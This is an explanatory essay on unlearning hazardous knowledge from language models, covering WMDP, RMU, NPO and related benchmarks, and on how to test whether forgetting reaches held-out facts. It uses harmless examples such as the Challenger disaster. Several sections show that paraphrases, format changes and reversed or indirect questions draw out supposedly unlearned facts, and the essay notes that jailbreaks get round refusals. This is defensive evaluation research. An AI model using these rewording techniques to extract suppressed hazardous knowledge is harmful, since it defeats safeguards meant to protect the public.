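# Does unlearning hazardous knowledge reach facts that were not in the forget data?

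## What a forget corpus is and what it is expected to remove

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge while keeping the rest. To do this with a language model, a developer collects two sets of text. The forget corpus, which many papers call the forget set, holds examples of what the model should lose, and the retain set holds examples of what it should keep. The developer then briefly trains the model further on both sets, at a small fraction of the cost of building it again.

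The idea of unlearning grew out of concerns about privacy. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have their data deleted, and *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) cites it and a Californian law as motives for much of the research. A company that has trained a model on someone's records cannot simply find those records in the model's weights and delete them.

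Safety became a motive for unlearning later. Large language models learn from web text, some of which would help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Developers can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but users keep finding prompts that get round the refusals (jailbreaks). Developers can also filter the training data, but *ConceptGuard* (2026) argues for removing knowledge after training, partly because web-scale data is hard to filter and outside parties who fine-tune a model may add hazardous text of their own. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) favour unlearning because a jailbreak gets nothing useful out of a model that no longer has the knowledge. Since virologists and security professionals need much of the same knowledge, Li, Pan and colleagues suggest serving the unlearned model to the public and the original to approved users.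 A separate dispute is whether current methods remove the knowledge from the weights or only stop the model from stating it.

### The training objective

Most of the methods fit one template. Pal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks*, write it as a search for the weights $\theta$ that minimize

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_f}\left[\ell_f(y\mid x;\theta)\right] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_r}\left[\ell_r(y\mid x;\theta)\right]$$

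Here $D_f$ is the forget corpus, $D_r$ is the retain set, $x$ is a prompt or the beginning of a text, and $y$ is what follows it. The forget loss $\ell_f$ falls as the model does worse on the forget corpus. The retain loss $\ell_r$ is low when the model still does well on the retain set, and the developer chooses $\lambda$ to set the relative weight of the two losses.

A fact that appears in neither set contributes nothing to either term of the objective. Training may still change how the model handles that fact, because all its facts share the same weights, but the objective does not determine whether the fact should be kept or removed. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024) describes the forget set as examples from inside the scope of the unlearning and the retain set as examples from outside it. A developer can even generate the forget examples artificially, from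 a description of the concept. The two sets therefore sample the scope without specifying exactly where it ends.

Gradient difference is about the simplest method that uses both sets. Ordinary training lowers a model's prediction error. Gradient difference raises the error on the forget corpus and lowers it on the retain set. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, which introduces a benchmark of invented author biographies, give the loss as

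$$L_{\text{diff}} = -L(S_F, w) + L(S_R, w)$$

where $w$ stands for the weights, $S_F$ and $S_R$ for the forget and retain sets, and $L$ for the average negative log-probability that the model gives to the correct text. They draw one retain example at random for every forget example. The trouble comes from the minus sign. Prediction error has no upper limit, so training can go on lowering the total for ever by making the forget texts less and less probable, and according to *Confess What You Know* (2026) the forget term often does dominate in practice. When Zhang and colleagues dropped the retain term altogether (plain gradient ascent), the model's general usefulness fell quickly to zero and its output turned into gibberish.

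Negative preference optimization, or NPO, is their repair. It borrows from direct preference optimization, a way of training a model on pairs of answers of which people preferred one. NPO keeps only the rejected half of each pair and puts the forget texts there:

$$L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

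The numerator is the probability that the model gives to the forget text, the denominator is the probability that the original model gave it, and $\beta$ is a positive constant. This loss cannot fall below zero. If $r$ is the ratio of the two probabilities, the gradient step is the gradient-ascent step multiplied by a weight of $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$. At the start $r=1$ and the weight is 1, so both methods begin in the same way. With $\beta=1$, the weight falls to about 0.18 once the text has a tenth of its original probability, and it keeps shrinking, so text the model has already lost has less and less effect on training. Zhang and colleagues show in theory that the model moves toward collapse exponentially more slowly than under gradient ascent. They get their best results by adding an ordinary retain loss.

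Representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU, works inside the model instead. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and each layer turns every token (a word or a piece of one) into a list of numbers, its activations. Li and colleagues pick one layer, usually an early one, and train the model so that on forget texts the activations there move to a fixed, meaningless target:

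$$L_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_f\sim D_f}\left[\frac{1}{L_f}\sum_{t\in x_f}\lVert M_{\text{updated}}(t)-c\cdot u\rVert_2^2\right]$$

$M_{\text{updated}}(t)$ is the activation for token $t$ in the model under training, $L_f$ is the number of tokens in the text, $u$ is a random direction chosen once at the start, and $c$ is a constant that makes the target large. The retain loss has the same shape, except that the target is the activation of the original, frozen model:

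$$L_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_r\sim D_r}\left[\frac{1}{L_r}\sum_{t\in x_r}\lVert M_{\text{updated}}(t)-M_{\text{frozen}}(t)\rVert_2^2\right]$$

The total loss is $L_{\text{forget}}+\alpha L_{\text{retain}}$, where $\alpha$ replaces $\lambda$, and training changes weights in only three layers. Li and colleagues' experiments suggest that later layers have difficulty processing the oversized activations.

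Gradient difference and NPO both lower the probability of particular strings. RMU's forget loss doesn't use questions or answers, and it applies to every token of a forget text, including articles and prepositions as well as technical terms. Forgetting under RMU might therefore depend more on a passage's subject or style than on any single fact in it, but we can't tell from the formula alone.

The first version of the WMDP paper used a method called CUT, which later versions replaced with RMU. The Center for AI Safety's announcement of the project, *The WMDP Benchmark*, still uses the old name. CUT steered the activations on hazardous text toward a direction meant to resemble a novice's. In further experiments, Li and colleagues found that the benefit came from the size of the activations and that the direction hardly mattered. RMU therefore uses a random direction at the same size, and it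 performs as well. This means the method doesn't work by making the model process a virology paper the way a layman would.

### How WMDP is built

*Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) still describes WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) as the standard dataset for unlearning hazardous knowledge. It contains a set of questions for measuring and separate bodies of text for training.

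The 3,668 questions (4,157 in the announcement) cover biology (1,273), cybersecurity (1,987) and chemistry (408). Each has four answer choices, so random guessing scores 25% on average. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions by imagining what an attacker would need to find out, and at least two experts from different organizations checked each one.

The WMDP questions deliberately leave out the most dangerous material, because a public list of it would help attackers. Li and colleagues sort knowledge into three levels. The lowest is general science, the middle is the precursors, neighbours and components of dangerous knowledge, and the highest is actual weapons instructions. WMDP tests only the middle level. Li and colleagues expect that removing this level will also remove much of the most dangerous level, and they checked this on a small set of private questions.

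For biology, the forget texts are papers from PubMed, the database of biomedical literature, including those the question writers had used. For cybersecurity, Li and colleagues collected passages from the code-hosting site GitHub by keyword. They had a language model, Mixtral, rate each passage from 0 to 10 for usable technical detail about offensive operations, and kept those that scored 9 or more. They did no unlearning in chemistry because they doubted that the benefit would outweigh the damage to the model's general abilities. They also assembled retain texts on ordinary biology and computing but did not use them in the end. Retain texts too close to the forget texts may reteach the model what it has just lost, so RMU did better with Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

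Li and colleagues emphasize that none of the WMDP questions are used in training. They contrast their goal of "unlearning an entire distribution of hazardous knowledge given limited samples" with unlearning for copyright or privacy. The benchmark supplies about 25,000 source articles, but Pal and colleagues point out that the standard RMU run used only the first 600.

On Zephyr-7B, a small open model, RMU cut accuracy on the biology questions from 63.7% to 31.2% and on the cybersecurity questions from 44.0% to 28.2%. The score on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, fell from 58.1% to 57.1%. So the effect of training on running prose carried over to multiple-choice questions that were not used in training. It is harder to tell how much it reached facts absent from the training texts. The collection of biology texts includes the papers behind the questions, so some of the tested facts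 may have appeared there in other words, while others did not, and the drop in accuracy combines both.

### Removing documents and removing knowledge

The word unlearning covers two goals, which Jia, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Erasure Illusion*, call data-level and knowledge-level. The data-level goal, document-level in plainer terms, is a model that behaves as though it had never trained on certain documents. This has an exact definition. If $A$ is the training procedure, $D$ the full training data and $D_f$ the documents to delete, the target is the model that $A$ produces from everything else:

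$$\theta_{\text{retr}} = A(D\setminus D_f)$$

*Causal Routing for Unlearning* (2026) defines exact unlearning as retraining a model without the forget data. This takes too much compute to be practical for a large model, but it gives researchers a standard that less compute-intensive methods should imitate. TOFU follows the definition closely. Maini and colleagues train a model on 20 questions and answers about each of 200 fictional authors, apply an unlearning method to remove some of the authors, and use a statistical test to compare the result with a model that never saw those authors. Because GPT-4 invented the authors, no other document contains information about them.

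The knowledge-level goal is to erase everything a model could learn or derive from the forget set. For example, Jia and colleagues say that many people who want a model to unlearn a novel would also expect the model to get worse at fan fiction based on it. They add that the forget set often covers only part of what people want removed, because other training texts may contain the same information.

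A harmless example shows how the two goals differ. In January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff. Suppose the training data includes a newspaper report and an encyclopedia entry that both give this number, and the forget corpus consists of the newspaper report. A model retrained without the report still answers 73 because it was trained on the encyclopedia entry. This is a perfect result by the document-level standard, and a model that had lost the number would count as slightly wrong because it would differ from the retrained one. But the unlearning has failed by the knowledge-level standard. Suppose the encyclopedia entry also explains the cause, a failed seal in the right-hand booster rocket, which was not yet known when the newspaper report was written. If the aim is to remove knowledge of the disaster, the method must also remove knowledge of the seal,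 and it can do so only by generalizing, because the forget corpus doesn't mention the seal.

Document-level unlearning also needs some reach. If the newspaper was the only source for a fact, the retrained model fails on that fact however the question is worded, and a model unlearned by an approximate method should fail too. Maini and colleagues worry that a method may change the output only around one particular query and give a false promise of unlearning. The unlearning only has to reach what the listed documents contributed, and the retrained model provides a reference for that limit. The knowledge-level goal has no such reference. One could in principle retrain without any text that bears on the subject, but that would require a complete list of such texts, which is not available. Jia and colleagues make a similar point about testing. Ordinary machine learning sets aside validation data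 to check whether a model has generalized, but unlearning has no natural validation set, because the forget set is the data to remove and usually nobody has identified the data close to it.

Hazardous knowledge falls on the knowledge-level side. Someone worried about biological weapons does not care which paper the model learned from.

### Four kinds of test item

Measuring how far forgetting extends beyond the forget corpus requires test questions whose relation to that corpus is known. Suppose the corpus states only that Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, and the developer wants the model to forget everything about the disaster. A test question can then relate to the corpus in one of four ways.

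- The same fact, reworded. The question might be how long Challenger had been flying when it came apart. It might also run backwards, as in one that Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, use for their own Challenger test: "Which space shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff?" The information is what the corpus contained, and only its form has changed.
- A fact inferable from others. The model may no longer produce the number 73 but still know that liftoff came at 11:38:00 in the morning, Florida time, and the break-up at 11:39:13. Subtraction brings the number back.
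- A different fact in the same field. The failed booster seal is one, and the size of the crew (seven) is another. Nobody could derive either from the 73 seconds.
- A procedure that uses such facts. An archivist wants to find the break-up in an uncut film of the launch, shot at 24 frames a second. The steps are to find the frame of liftoff, multiply 73 by 24, and count forward 1,752 frames.

Some questions test both rewording and inference. Peleg and colleagues, for example, also ask how many seconds into the flight the disaster of January 1986 occurred. The corpus contains the answer, but the model must first work out which disaster the question means. Inference can also run in the opposite direction from the clock example. If the corpus gave the two clock times and the test asked for the interval, the held-out fact would follow from facts in the corpus.

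Unlike the other items, the procedure can remain in a model that has lost the facts it uses. A model that has forgotten the 73 seconds can still take the archivist through the film if the archivist types in the number. WMDP's filter for the GitHub passages selects texts with procedural detail, but its test is multiple choice, so the model never has to work through a procedure. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a model with a high score may lack the reasoning ability to combine its knowledge into a sequence of steps. They take a low score as a sign that the model probably lacks the knowledge needed to help an attacker. The archivist's case casts some doubt on that inference, at least where the user can supply the missing facts from elsewhere.

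Anyone who wants a model to forget the 73 seconds wants it to forget them however the question is worded, but people can disagree about whether it should also forget other facts in the same field. Peleg and colleagues treat the year of Challenger's first flight and the loss of another shuttle, Columbia, as knowledge to keep, and they arrange such neighbouring facts in 16 tiers by distance from the disaster. A developer who wanted to remove knowledge of shuttle accidents in general would call it a failure if the model still answered questions about Columbia. Li and colleagues faced a similar choice in biology. They wrote mostly offensive knowledge into WMDP and were wary of including defensive knowledge such as biosafety protocols, because losing it would hurt legitimate users.

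## How to test forgetting on facts left out of training

A held-out fact is one that the model should forget even though the forget corpus never states it, even in paraphrase, such as the failed booster seal in the Challenger example. The basic test compares the model's scores on questions about such facts before and after unlearning. The comparison is informative only if the model knew the fact beforehand, the corpus lacks it, and nobody could work it out from what the corpus contains. Each condition fails for some WMDP questions.

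### Whether the model knew the fact

A model can't forget something it never knew, so Deeb and Roger look for questions that models answer well before unlearning (*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, 2024). But models can sometimes pick the right answer to a multiple-choice question from the choices alone, without knowing the fact. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a paper on filtering training data, reports that three models all answered 405 of WMDP's 1,273 biology questions (32%) correctly without seeing the question. Random guessing would produce about 20 such cases, so the other 868 questions make a better test.

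Researchers can also teach the model invented facts first, as Maini and colleagues did with fictional authors and Deeb and Roger did with random names and birth years. But facts learned in a short extra round of training may not behave like facts from the original training. In a forum post, *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM*, Roger warns that tests on facts added this way may make unlearning look more reliable than it is, though the evidence for this comes from a single dataset.

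### Whether the corpus contains the fact

Some studies test forgetting on the same questions they use as the forget set. *EvoMU* (2026), which compares candidate training objectives, unlearns WMDP's biology questions and then measures forgetting by accuracy on them. This is a reasonable check that the training worked, but it includes no held-out facts. A test set labeled "holdout" may not include any either. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (Sondej and Yang, 2025) reports all its results on a holdout set of WMDP questions, but the sentences it unlearns include the facts behind those questions. The split only separates the questions used for development from those used for the reported results.

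It is harder to tell which facts are missing from the texts that come with WMDP. *SHRED* (2026), which introduces another unlearning method, includes a rough check that searches the corpus for any word of seven or more characters from each correct answer. It finds a match for 92.9% of the biology questions and 46.1% of the cybersecurity questions, but many of these matches are irrelevant. Of the first five cybersecurity matches, only one passage was relevant to its question. In another case, a question about computer memory matched a passage about network hardware because both contained the word "address".

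From this, *SHRED* estimates that the corpus covers only 10–15% of the cybersecurity questions. I would treat that number as very rough, since one real match in five is compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 70%. The search can also miss a passage that states the fact in different words. Still, only the biology texts include the papers behind the questions, so the cybersecurity half of WMDP is probably much closer to a held-out test than the biology questions are.

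Automatic checks for overlap between training and test data can miss reworded duplicates. *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026) turns each prompt and answer into a hash, a short code computed from the text, and finds no hash that appears in both the training and test material. But two texts normally share a hash only if they are identical after minor clean-up. WMDP contains two questions that ask, in different word orders, what "grunts" are in the context of a program called Covenant. A comparison of hashes would treat them as unrelated.

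### Whether other facts give it away

Leakage is shared information that lets someone work out a fact in one part of a split from facts in another. Deeb and Roger want facts so independent that someone who knew all but one, plus the rest of the training data, still couldn't realistically guess the last. Two of their examples are that Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975 and that Pac-Man came out in 1980.

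Duplicate questions are the obvious source of leakage. If one copy of a question goes into the forget corpus and the other into the test, the test measures whether forgetting carries over to a rewording, but the result looks like forgetting of a new fact. WMDP's skill questions cause a larger problem. Many of them show the model a piece of code and ask what it does, or which input would produce a certain output. In the first version of the WMDP paper, Li and colleagues count 410 questions on reviewing assembly code (a low-level programming language), 380 on reviewing functions and 300 on dissecting network packets, which together make up 49% of the 2,225 cybersecurity questions. Such questions depend more on a few abilities than on hundreds of separate facts. If unlearning training on half of them damages the model's ability to read code, its score on the other half will fall too, and forgetting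 will appear to have spread to hundreds of unseen facts.

Deeb and Roger made a filtered version, WMDP-Deduped, to reduce the leakage. They left out chemistry and removed skill questions by searching for stock phrases such as "What is the output". To find duplicates, they used an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They compared questions with questions and answers with answers, and removed duplicates using a similarity threshold of 0.7 for cybersecurity and 0.6 for biology. They also read pairs just below the thresholds to check that they concerned different facts. Of 3,260 questions, 785 remained. They report that most of the discarded questions were false positives, so the filtering also removed many usable questions.

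Even this filter can't guarantee independence. Jia and colleagues argue that distance between embeddings is a poor guide to whether two texts share information, since fan fiction can have an embedding far from that of the novel it builds on. A more direct check is to train a model that knows none of the facts on one part of the split and see whether it improves on the other. Deeb and Roger did this with their invented birthdays, and the best score was 31.2%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. But this check requires a model that doesn't know the facts, and the unlearning test requires one that does. Getting both models is easy with invented facts but very hard with facts from the web.

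Small mistakes in a dataset can change a test's result. The first version of the birthday data listed a few names twice with different birth years, and retraining on some of the forgotten birthdays brought back the others. After a reviewer asked about duplicates, Deeb and Roger replaced them, and the result reversed for two of the three unlearning methods.

### Ways of choosing the held-out facts

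The easiest method is to split one question set at random. Suppose a developer has 1,000 questions on a subject, turns 800 into forget texts and tests on the other 200. The two groups will be about equally difficult and similar in style, which makes the comparison fair. Deeb and Roger divide their data into fifths like this, but they unlearn all five and keep one fifth out of the later retraining. To test whether forgetting extends to facts outside the forget data, a developer would have to leave that fifth out of the unlearning as well.

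A test is also weaker when the held-out facts are worded like the forget data. Sondej and Yang find that unlearning "The capital of France is Paris" affects "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84% as strongly, by a measure that compares the weight updates for the two facts. A random split of questions about capitals would therefore show a lot of transfer, much of which might come from the shared sentence pattern.

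Splitting by subject reduces both problems. Deeb and Roger sort the subjects of MMLU into ten categories that share little information. But the subjects can be too unrelated, since nobody expects or wants a model trained to forget medicine to forget law as well. The held-out subject has to be part of what the unlearning is meant to remove. If a developer wants to remove knowledge of all shuttle accidents, for example, the corpus could cover Challenger and the test could cover Columbia.

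One proposal combines a random split of questions with controls from other subjects. In a discussion of benchmarks in the comments on *Deep Forgetting & Unlearning for Safely-Scoped LLMs* (2023), a LessWrong post by scasper, scasper suggested unlearning each of several textbooks and testing the model on exams in every subject. Gabe M preferred MMLU, which has development, validation and test questions for each of its 57 subjects. The unlearning method would train on one subject's development and validation questions. It would be scored on that subject's test questions, where accuracy should fall to 25%, and on the other 56 subjects, where accuracy should stay the same.

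Gabe M proposed showing an unlearning method only some of a subject's MMLU questions, so that it has to generalize to the rest, because a textbook might contain nearly all the facts in the exam. Generalization matters for safety because developers may want to remove everything in a category such as bioweapons knowledge without knowing every dangerous fact in it, and I think this is the right reason to want held-out tests. However, the proposal does not include a check for leakage between a subject's development and test questions, which a serious version would need.

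Private questions help when the facts are too dangerous to publish. Li and colleagues used a private set of 122 biology questions that experts had flagged as sensitive. Keeping the questions private prevents other developers from training on them, even by accident, but it also prevents outsiders from checking them for leakage. The forget corpus may still contain the answers.

Language models can also write test material. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) describes using Gemini Flash to write questions and answers from the WMDP texts. It used them for training, because methods that trained on the original texts could reach a low loss without the forgetting carrying over to the WMDP test. The same technique could produce held-out questions from passages outside the forget corpus.

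Jia and colleagues generate test sentences from the forget set. They train a copy of the original model on the forget set, then repeatedly rephrase forget sentences to move them away from the originals in embedding space. They keep a sentence only if it is fluent, far enough from its nearest neighbours in the forget set, and more probable under the copy than under the original model. In 61.1% of their scenarios, measures of forgetting differed noticeably between these sentences and the forget set, and the new sentences mostly looked less forgotten. This is good evidence that scores on the forget set can be misleading, but it isn't a clean test of held-out facts, because the procedure picks sentences that a model can learn from the forget set.

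### The transfer ratio

Once the questions are in order, a simple ratio measures how far forgetting has spread:

$$\text{transfer ratio}=\frac{\text{accuracy lost on held-out facts}}{\text{accuracy lost on facts in the forget corpus}}$$

A hypothetical model scores 65% on both groups of four-choice questions before unlearning. Afterward, it scores 27% on the facts in the corpus and 45% on the held-out facts. Those are drops of 38 and 20 points, so the ratio is 20/38, or 0.53. This means the model's accuracy fell about half as much on the held-out facts as on the facts in the corpus. A ratio of 0 would mean that its accuracy on the held-out facts did not fall.

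Guessing would score 25%, so ignorance can lower this model's score by at most 40 points. At 27% on the facts in the corpus, it has lost nearly everything measurable, and at 45% on the held-out facts, it has lost half of what it could. A score well below 25% is a warning sign, because a model that reliably avoids the right answers must have some information about them.

The floor also distorts the ratio if the two groups start at different levels. Suppose the model had started at 45% on the held-out facts and fallen to 25%. The ratio would again be 0.53, although the model had lost everything the test could detect. So the two groups should have similar starting scores, or those scores should at least be reported next to the ratio. Guessable questions make this worse by raising the floor. A model that had lost all its biology knowledge but could still exploit the cues in those 405 WMDP questions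 would get those right and about a quarter of the other 868 by chance, scoring about 49%.

### Control questions

A broken model can also produce a ratio near 1. If unlearning leaves the model answering "A" to every question, it will score about 25% on the forget corpus, the held-out facts and everything else, so the ratio will be about 1. The test therefore needs control questions on unrelated subjects, in the same multiple-choice format, and the model's accuracy on them should hardly change after unlearning.

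As a control, it is better to report scores for each subject than only a broad average, which can hide a large loss in one subject. If a model falls from 65% to 25% on one of MMLU's 57 subjects and its other scores stay the same, the average over subjects drops by only 0.7 points. Separate scores are especially useful for subjects close to what the developer wants to remove.

The result can depend on how much damage to the model the test allows. Deeb and Roger mainly report models whose accuracy on the retain questions fell by no more than 5%. Sondej and Yang stop their own method once the model's prediction error on Wikipedia text rises by 0.1%. Under the same limit, neither of two older methods they tested, gradient difference and Circuit Breakers, lowered accuracy on the hazardous questions by more than one percentage point. A transfer ratio computed from such a small loss would be almost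 entirely noise.

### Sampling error

Held-out sets tend to be small, so chance matters even when the design is sound. For an accuracy $p$ on $n$ independent questions, the usual 95% interval is

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 122 questions and an accuracy of 30%, the 95% margin of error is $1.96\sqrt{0.3\times0.7/122}\approx0.081$, or about 8 percentage points. The model's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 38%, a range that includes the 25% expected from guessing.

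The transfer ratio depends on differences, and these are noisier than single scores. If the hypothetical model's fall from 65% to 45% came from two separate sets of 122 questions, the interval on the 20-point drop would be about plus or minus 12 points. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends comparing models question by question instead. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) gives the standard error for such a paired comparison as

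$$SE_{\text{paired}}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_i(d_i-\bar d)^2}$$

where $d_i$ is the change in the score on question $i$ and $\bar d$ is the average change. Suppose 25% of the answers go from right to wrong and 5% go from wrong to right. The interval then shrinks to about 9 points. Even if we treat the 38-point loss on the corpus facts as exact, the transfer ratio could still lie anywhere from about 0.29 to 0.76.

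Near-duplicates make these intervals too narrow, because two versions of one question aren't independent evidence. In the extreme case, the 122 questions would be 61 pairs, and the model would always answer both questions in a pair correctly or both incorrectly. The interval around 30% would then grow from ±8 points to about ±11.5. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* gives a clustered standard error, which adds a term for how much scores on related questions vary together.

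Removing the duplicates makes for a cleaner test but leaves fewer questions. One fifth of WMDP-Deduped is 157 questions, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about ±7 points at 30% accuracy. Narrowing it to ±3 points would take roughly 900 independent held-out questions, more than WMDP-Deduped contains.

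## The same fact asked in another way

Reach to reworded questions is the easiest kind to test, because the forget corpus contains the fact being asked about. Rewording also affects every other test, because if a small change of wording gets the model to give a fact it seemed to have forgotten, ordinary tests overstate how much it has forgotten, both for facts in the corpus and for held-out ones.

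### Paraphrases and worst-case scoring

In *Unlearning That Lasts*, Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025) built a dataset called Lesser Known Facts to test whether forgetting holds when a question is reworded. It has 100 questions to forget and 400 to retain. The forget questions cover the Challenger disaster, the Salem witch trials, the Cod Wars between Britain and Iceland, the 1883 eruption of Krakatoa and the Battle of Talas. The answers are single words or short phrases that a model is unlikely to guess. Three small language models each wrote five paraphrases of every forget question for the test, and a fourth model wrote different ones for training.

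Singh and colleagues give the model each of the 15 test paraphrases twice, once alone and once after three random examples from the retain set, because the examples sometimes draw out an answer that the question alone does not. They use worst-case scoring, which counts a fact as forgotten only if no version produces the right answer. In one of their examples, a model gave Bruce Lee's birth year as 1882 when completing a sentence, but correctly gave 1940 when the same item began with "When was".

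Worst-case scoring raised the share of facts that the original Llama-3.2-3B knew by 31 percentage points, to 76%, and raised the share for unlearned versions by up to 29 points. On RWKU, an older benchmark about famous people, adding nine paraphrases of each question raised the share by 17 points for the original model and by 6 to 28 points for the unlearned versions. Testing with single questions therefore made some methods look much better than they were. With worst-case scoring on Lesser Known Facts, gradient difference left 2% of facts known, NPO 6% and RMU 19%.

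Part of any such rise is plain arithmetic. If each of $n$ variants leaks the answer with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If 15 variants of a question each leak the fact 5% of the time, independently of one another, the worst-case score is 54%, the chance that at least one leaks. Real variants of one question are not independent. In the extreme case, all 15 leak together or none does, and the worst-case score stays at 5%. A score of 54% could therefore come from a model that gives the right answer 5% of the time or from one that gives it more than half the time. Grading mistakes accumulate in the same way. If the language model that grades the answers wrongly accepted 1% of bad ones, independently, 30 attempts per fact would make 26% of forgotten facts look known.

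The security argument for worst-case scoring is that someone looking for hazardous information can try as many wordings as they like and needs only one to work, so an average over wordings understates the danger. But the attacker, unlike the grader, has no answer key. An attacker who gets fourteen different wrong dates and one right one can't tell which to believe, while one who gets fourteen refusals and then a date has good reason to believe it. The importance of a rare leak therefore depends on the model's other answers, which the worst-case score leaves out. It is best to report the average alongside the worst-case score, and to score the original model in the same way.

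### Changing the format

A paraphrase usually keeps the format of the question, but Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, changed the format and kept the fact. They use "form-dependent bias" to mean forgetting that depends on how the training examples express the knowledge. Their benchmark, ORT, covers 200 well-known people and uses four formats: a plain question, a sentence with a blank, a multiple-choice question, and a plain question whose answer the model must spell out character by character. The multiple-choice items test the same facts as the blanks, and the spelling items the same facts as the plain questions.

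Ye and colleagues gave each method its usual type of training data. Gradient ascent and NPO used running text about each person. Rejection tuning used questions paired with refusals, and direct preference optimization (DPO) used questions with a refusal as the preferred answer and the model's original answer as the rejected one. The table gives the relative fall in the probability of the correct answer on Llama-3-8B, with the falls for people whose facts the model was supposed to keep in brackets. Ye and colleagues designed the method in the last row.

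| Method | Plain question | Blank | Multiple choice | Spelled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 42% (8%) | 49% (21%) | 20% (8%) | 15% (4%) |
| NPO | 47% (6%) | 53% (21%) | 20% (7%) | 17% (5%) |
| Rejection tuning | 58% (48%) | 34% (29%) | 6% (5%) | 19% (14%) |
| DPO | 49% (33%) | 27% (20%) | 4% (1%) | 12% (6%) |
| ROCR | 71% (3%) | 60% (8%) | 24% (3%) | 29% (2%) |

Rejection tuning had its largest effect on plain questions, the format it trained on. Most of that effect came from refusing questions in general, since the probability of correct answers about other people fell almost as far. It had almost no effect on the target knowledge in multiple-choice questions. The effects of gradient ascent and NPO carried over well from running text to plain questions and fill-in-the-blank questions. They carried over less well when the answer was a letter such as "A" or a string of separate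 characters, tokens that training had never made less likely.

The multiple-choice figures somewhat understate the unlearning. Guessing gives the right letter 25% of the time, so its probability could fall only from 71% to 25%. Gradient ascent achieved 31% of that possible drop and rejection tuning 9%, which narrows the gap between formats without closing it. The spelled-out figures can overstate unlearning. On another model, Mistral-7B, for example, NPO cut the probability of spelled-out answers by 80% for the people the model was meant to forget, but also by 72% for the people it was meant to retain, because the model had mostly lost the ability to spell out answers.

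ROCR (rank-one concept redirection) edits one weight matrix so that the model's internal representation of one person becomes that of another. For example, the edited model answers questions about Stephen King using its information about Donald Trump. The edit takes 21 seconds, compared with almost 13 minutes for NPO, and on Llama it had the largest effect in every question format, though it was still least effective on multiple-choice questions. It changes the activation at the end of the person's name, so it may do nothing when a question leaves the name out.

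### Reversed and indirect questions

Peleg and colleagues built their benchmark, SUITE (July 2026), partly to test such questions. It has four forget topics: the Challenger disaster, the Salem witch trials, Steve Jobs's illness and Britney Spears's conservatorship. For each topic, they listed 25 facts and turned each into three questions. A direct question names the topic and asks for the fact. A reversed question states the fact and asks for the topic. An indirect question uses clues to ask for the fact without naming the topic.

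Each question has 15 variants: ten paraphrases and five fill-in-the-blank sentences. One language model wrote the training variants and another wrote the test variants. The training data contains direct and reversed questions, while indirect ones appear only in the test. A fact counts as known if any variant of any form draws it out, with or without retained questions placed in front, so there are at least 90 attempts per fact. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, 60% of the facts would count as known.

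To measure the effect of the training data, Peleg and colleagues also built an older-style set modelled on Lesser Known Facts. It has the same 25 direct Challenger questions, with 15 variants each, but no reversed ones. Its retain questions cover only neighbouring subjects such as the loss of Columbia and the Apollo 1 fire. They trained Llama-3.2-3B on each set and ran the full SUITE test both times. In the table, the number before each arrow is the percentage of Challenger facts still known after older-style training, and the number after it is the percentage after SUITE training. The PDU method treats unlearning as a constrained optimization problem. JensUn comes from Singh and colleagues, and JensUn++ is Peleg and colleagues' extension of it.

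| Method | Direct | Direct or indirect | Reversed | Any form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 92 | 92 | 100 | 100 |
| Gradient difference | 0 → 4 | 12 → 4 | 8 → 0 | 16 → 4 |
| NPO | 16 → 8 | 28 → 12 | 92 → 0 | 96 → 12 |
| PDU | 12 → 12 | 24 → 20 | 92 → 24 | 92 → 36 |
| RMU | 4 → 8 | 80 → 68 | 100 → 96 | 100 → 100 |
| JensUn | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 12 → 0 | 12 → 0 |
| JensUn++ | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 4 → 0 | 4 → 0 |

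The test covers 25 facts, so each is worth four percentage points. After older-style training, direct questions drew out only one fact from the RMU model. Indirect questions drew out 20, and all the question forms together drew out all 25. For NPO, the count rose from four to 24. The sample is small enough that a score of 0 out of 25 is compatible with a true rate as high as 11%, but chance does not explain the RMU model's rise from one fact to 20.

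Another part of SUITE suggests why RMU did so badly. Peleg and colleagues asked each model ten harmless questions containing the word "Challenger", including one about the Dodge muscle car and one about the ship that gave Challenger Deep its name. The RMU model produced gibberish for all ten. When they wrote the word with a small "c", the model gave normal-looking answers. Training had apparently tied the disruption to one capitalized word. Indirect questions leave that word out and reversed questions have it as the answer, so neither kind would have triggered the disruption.

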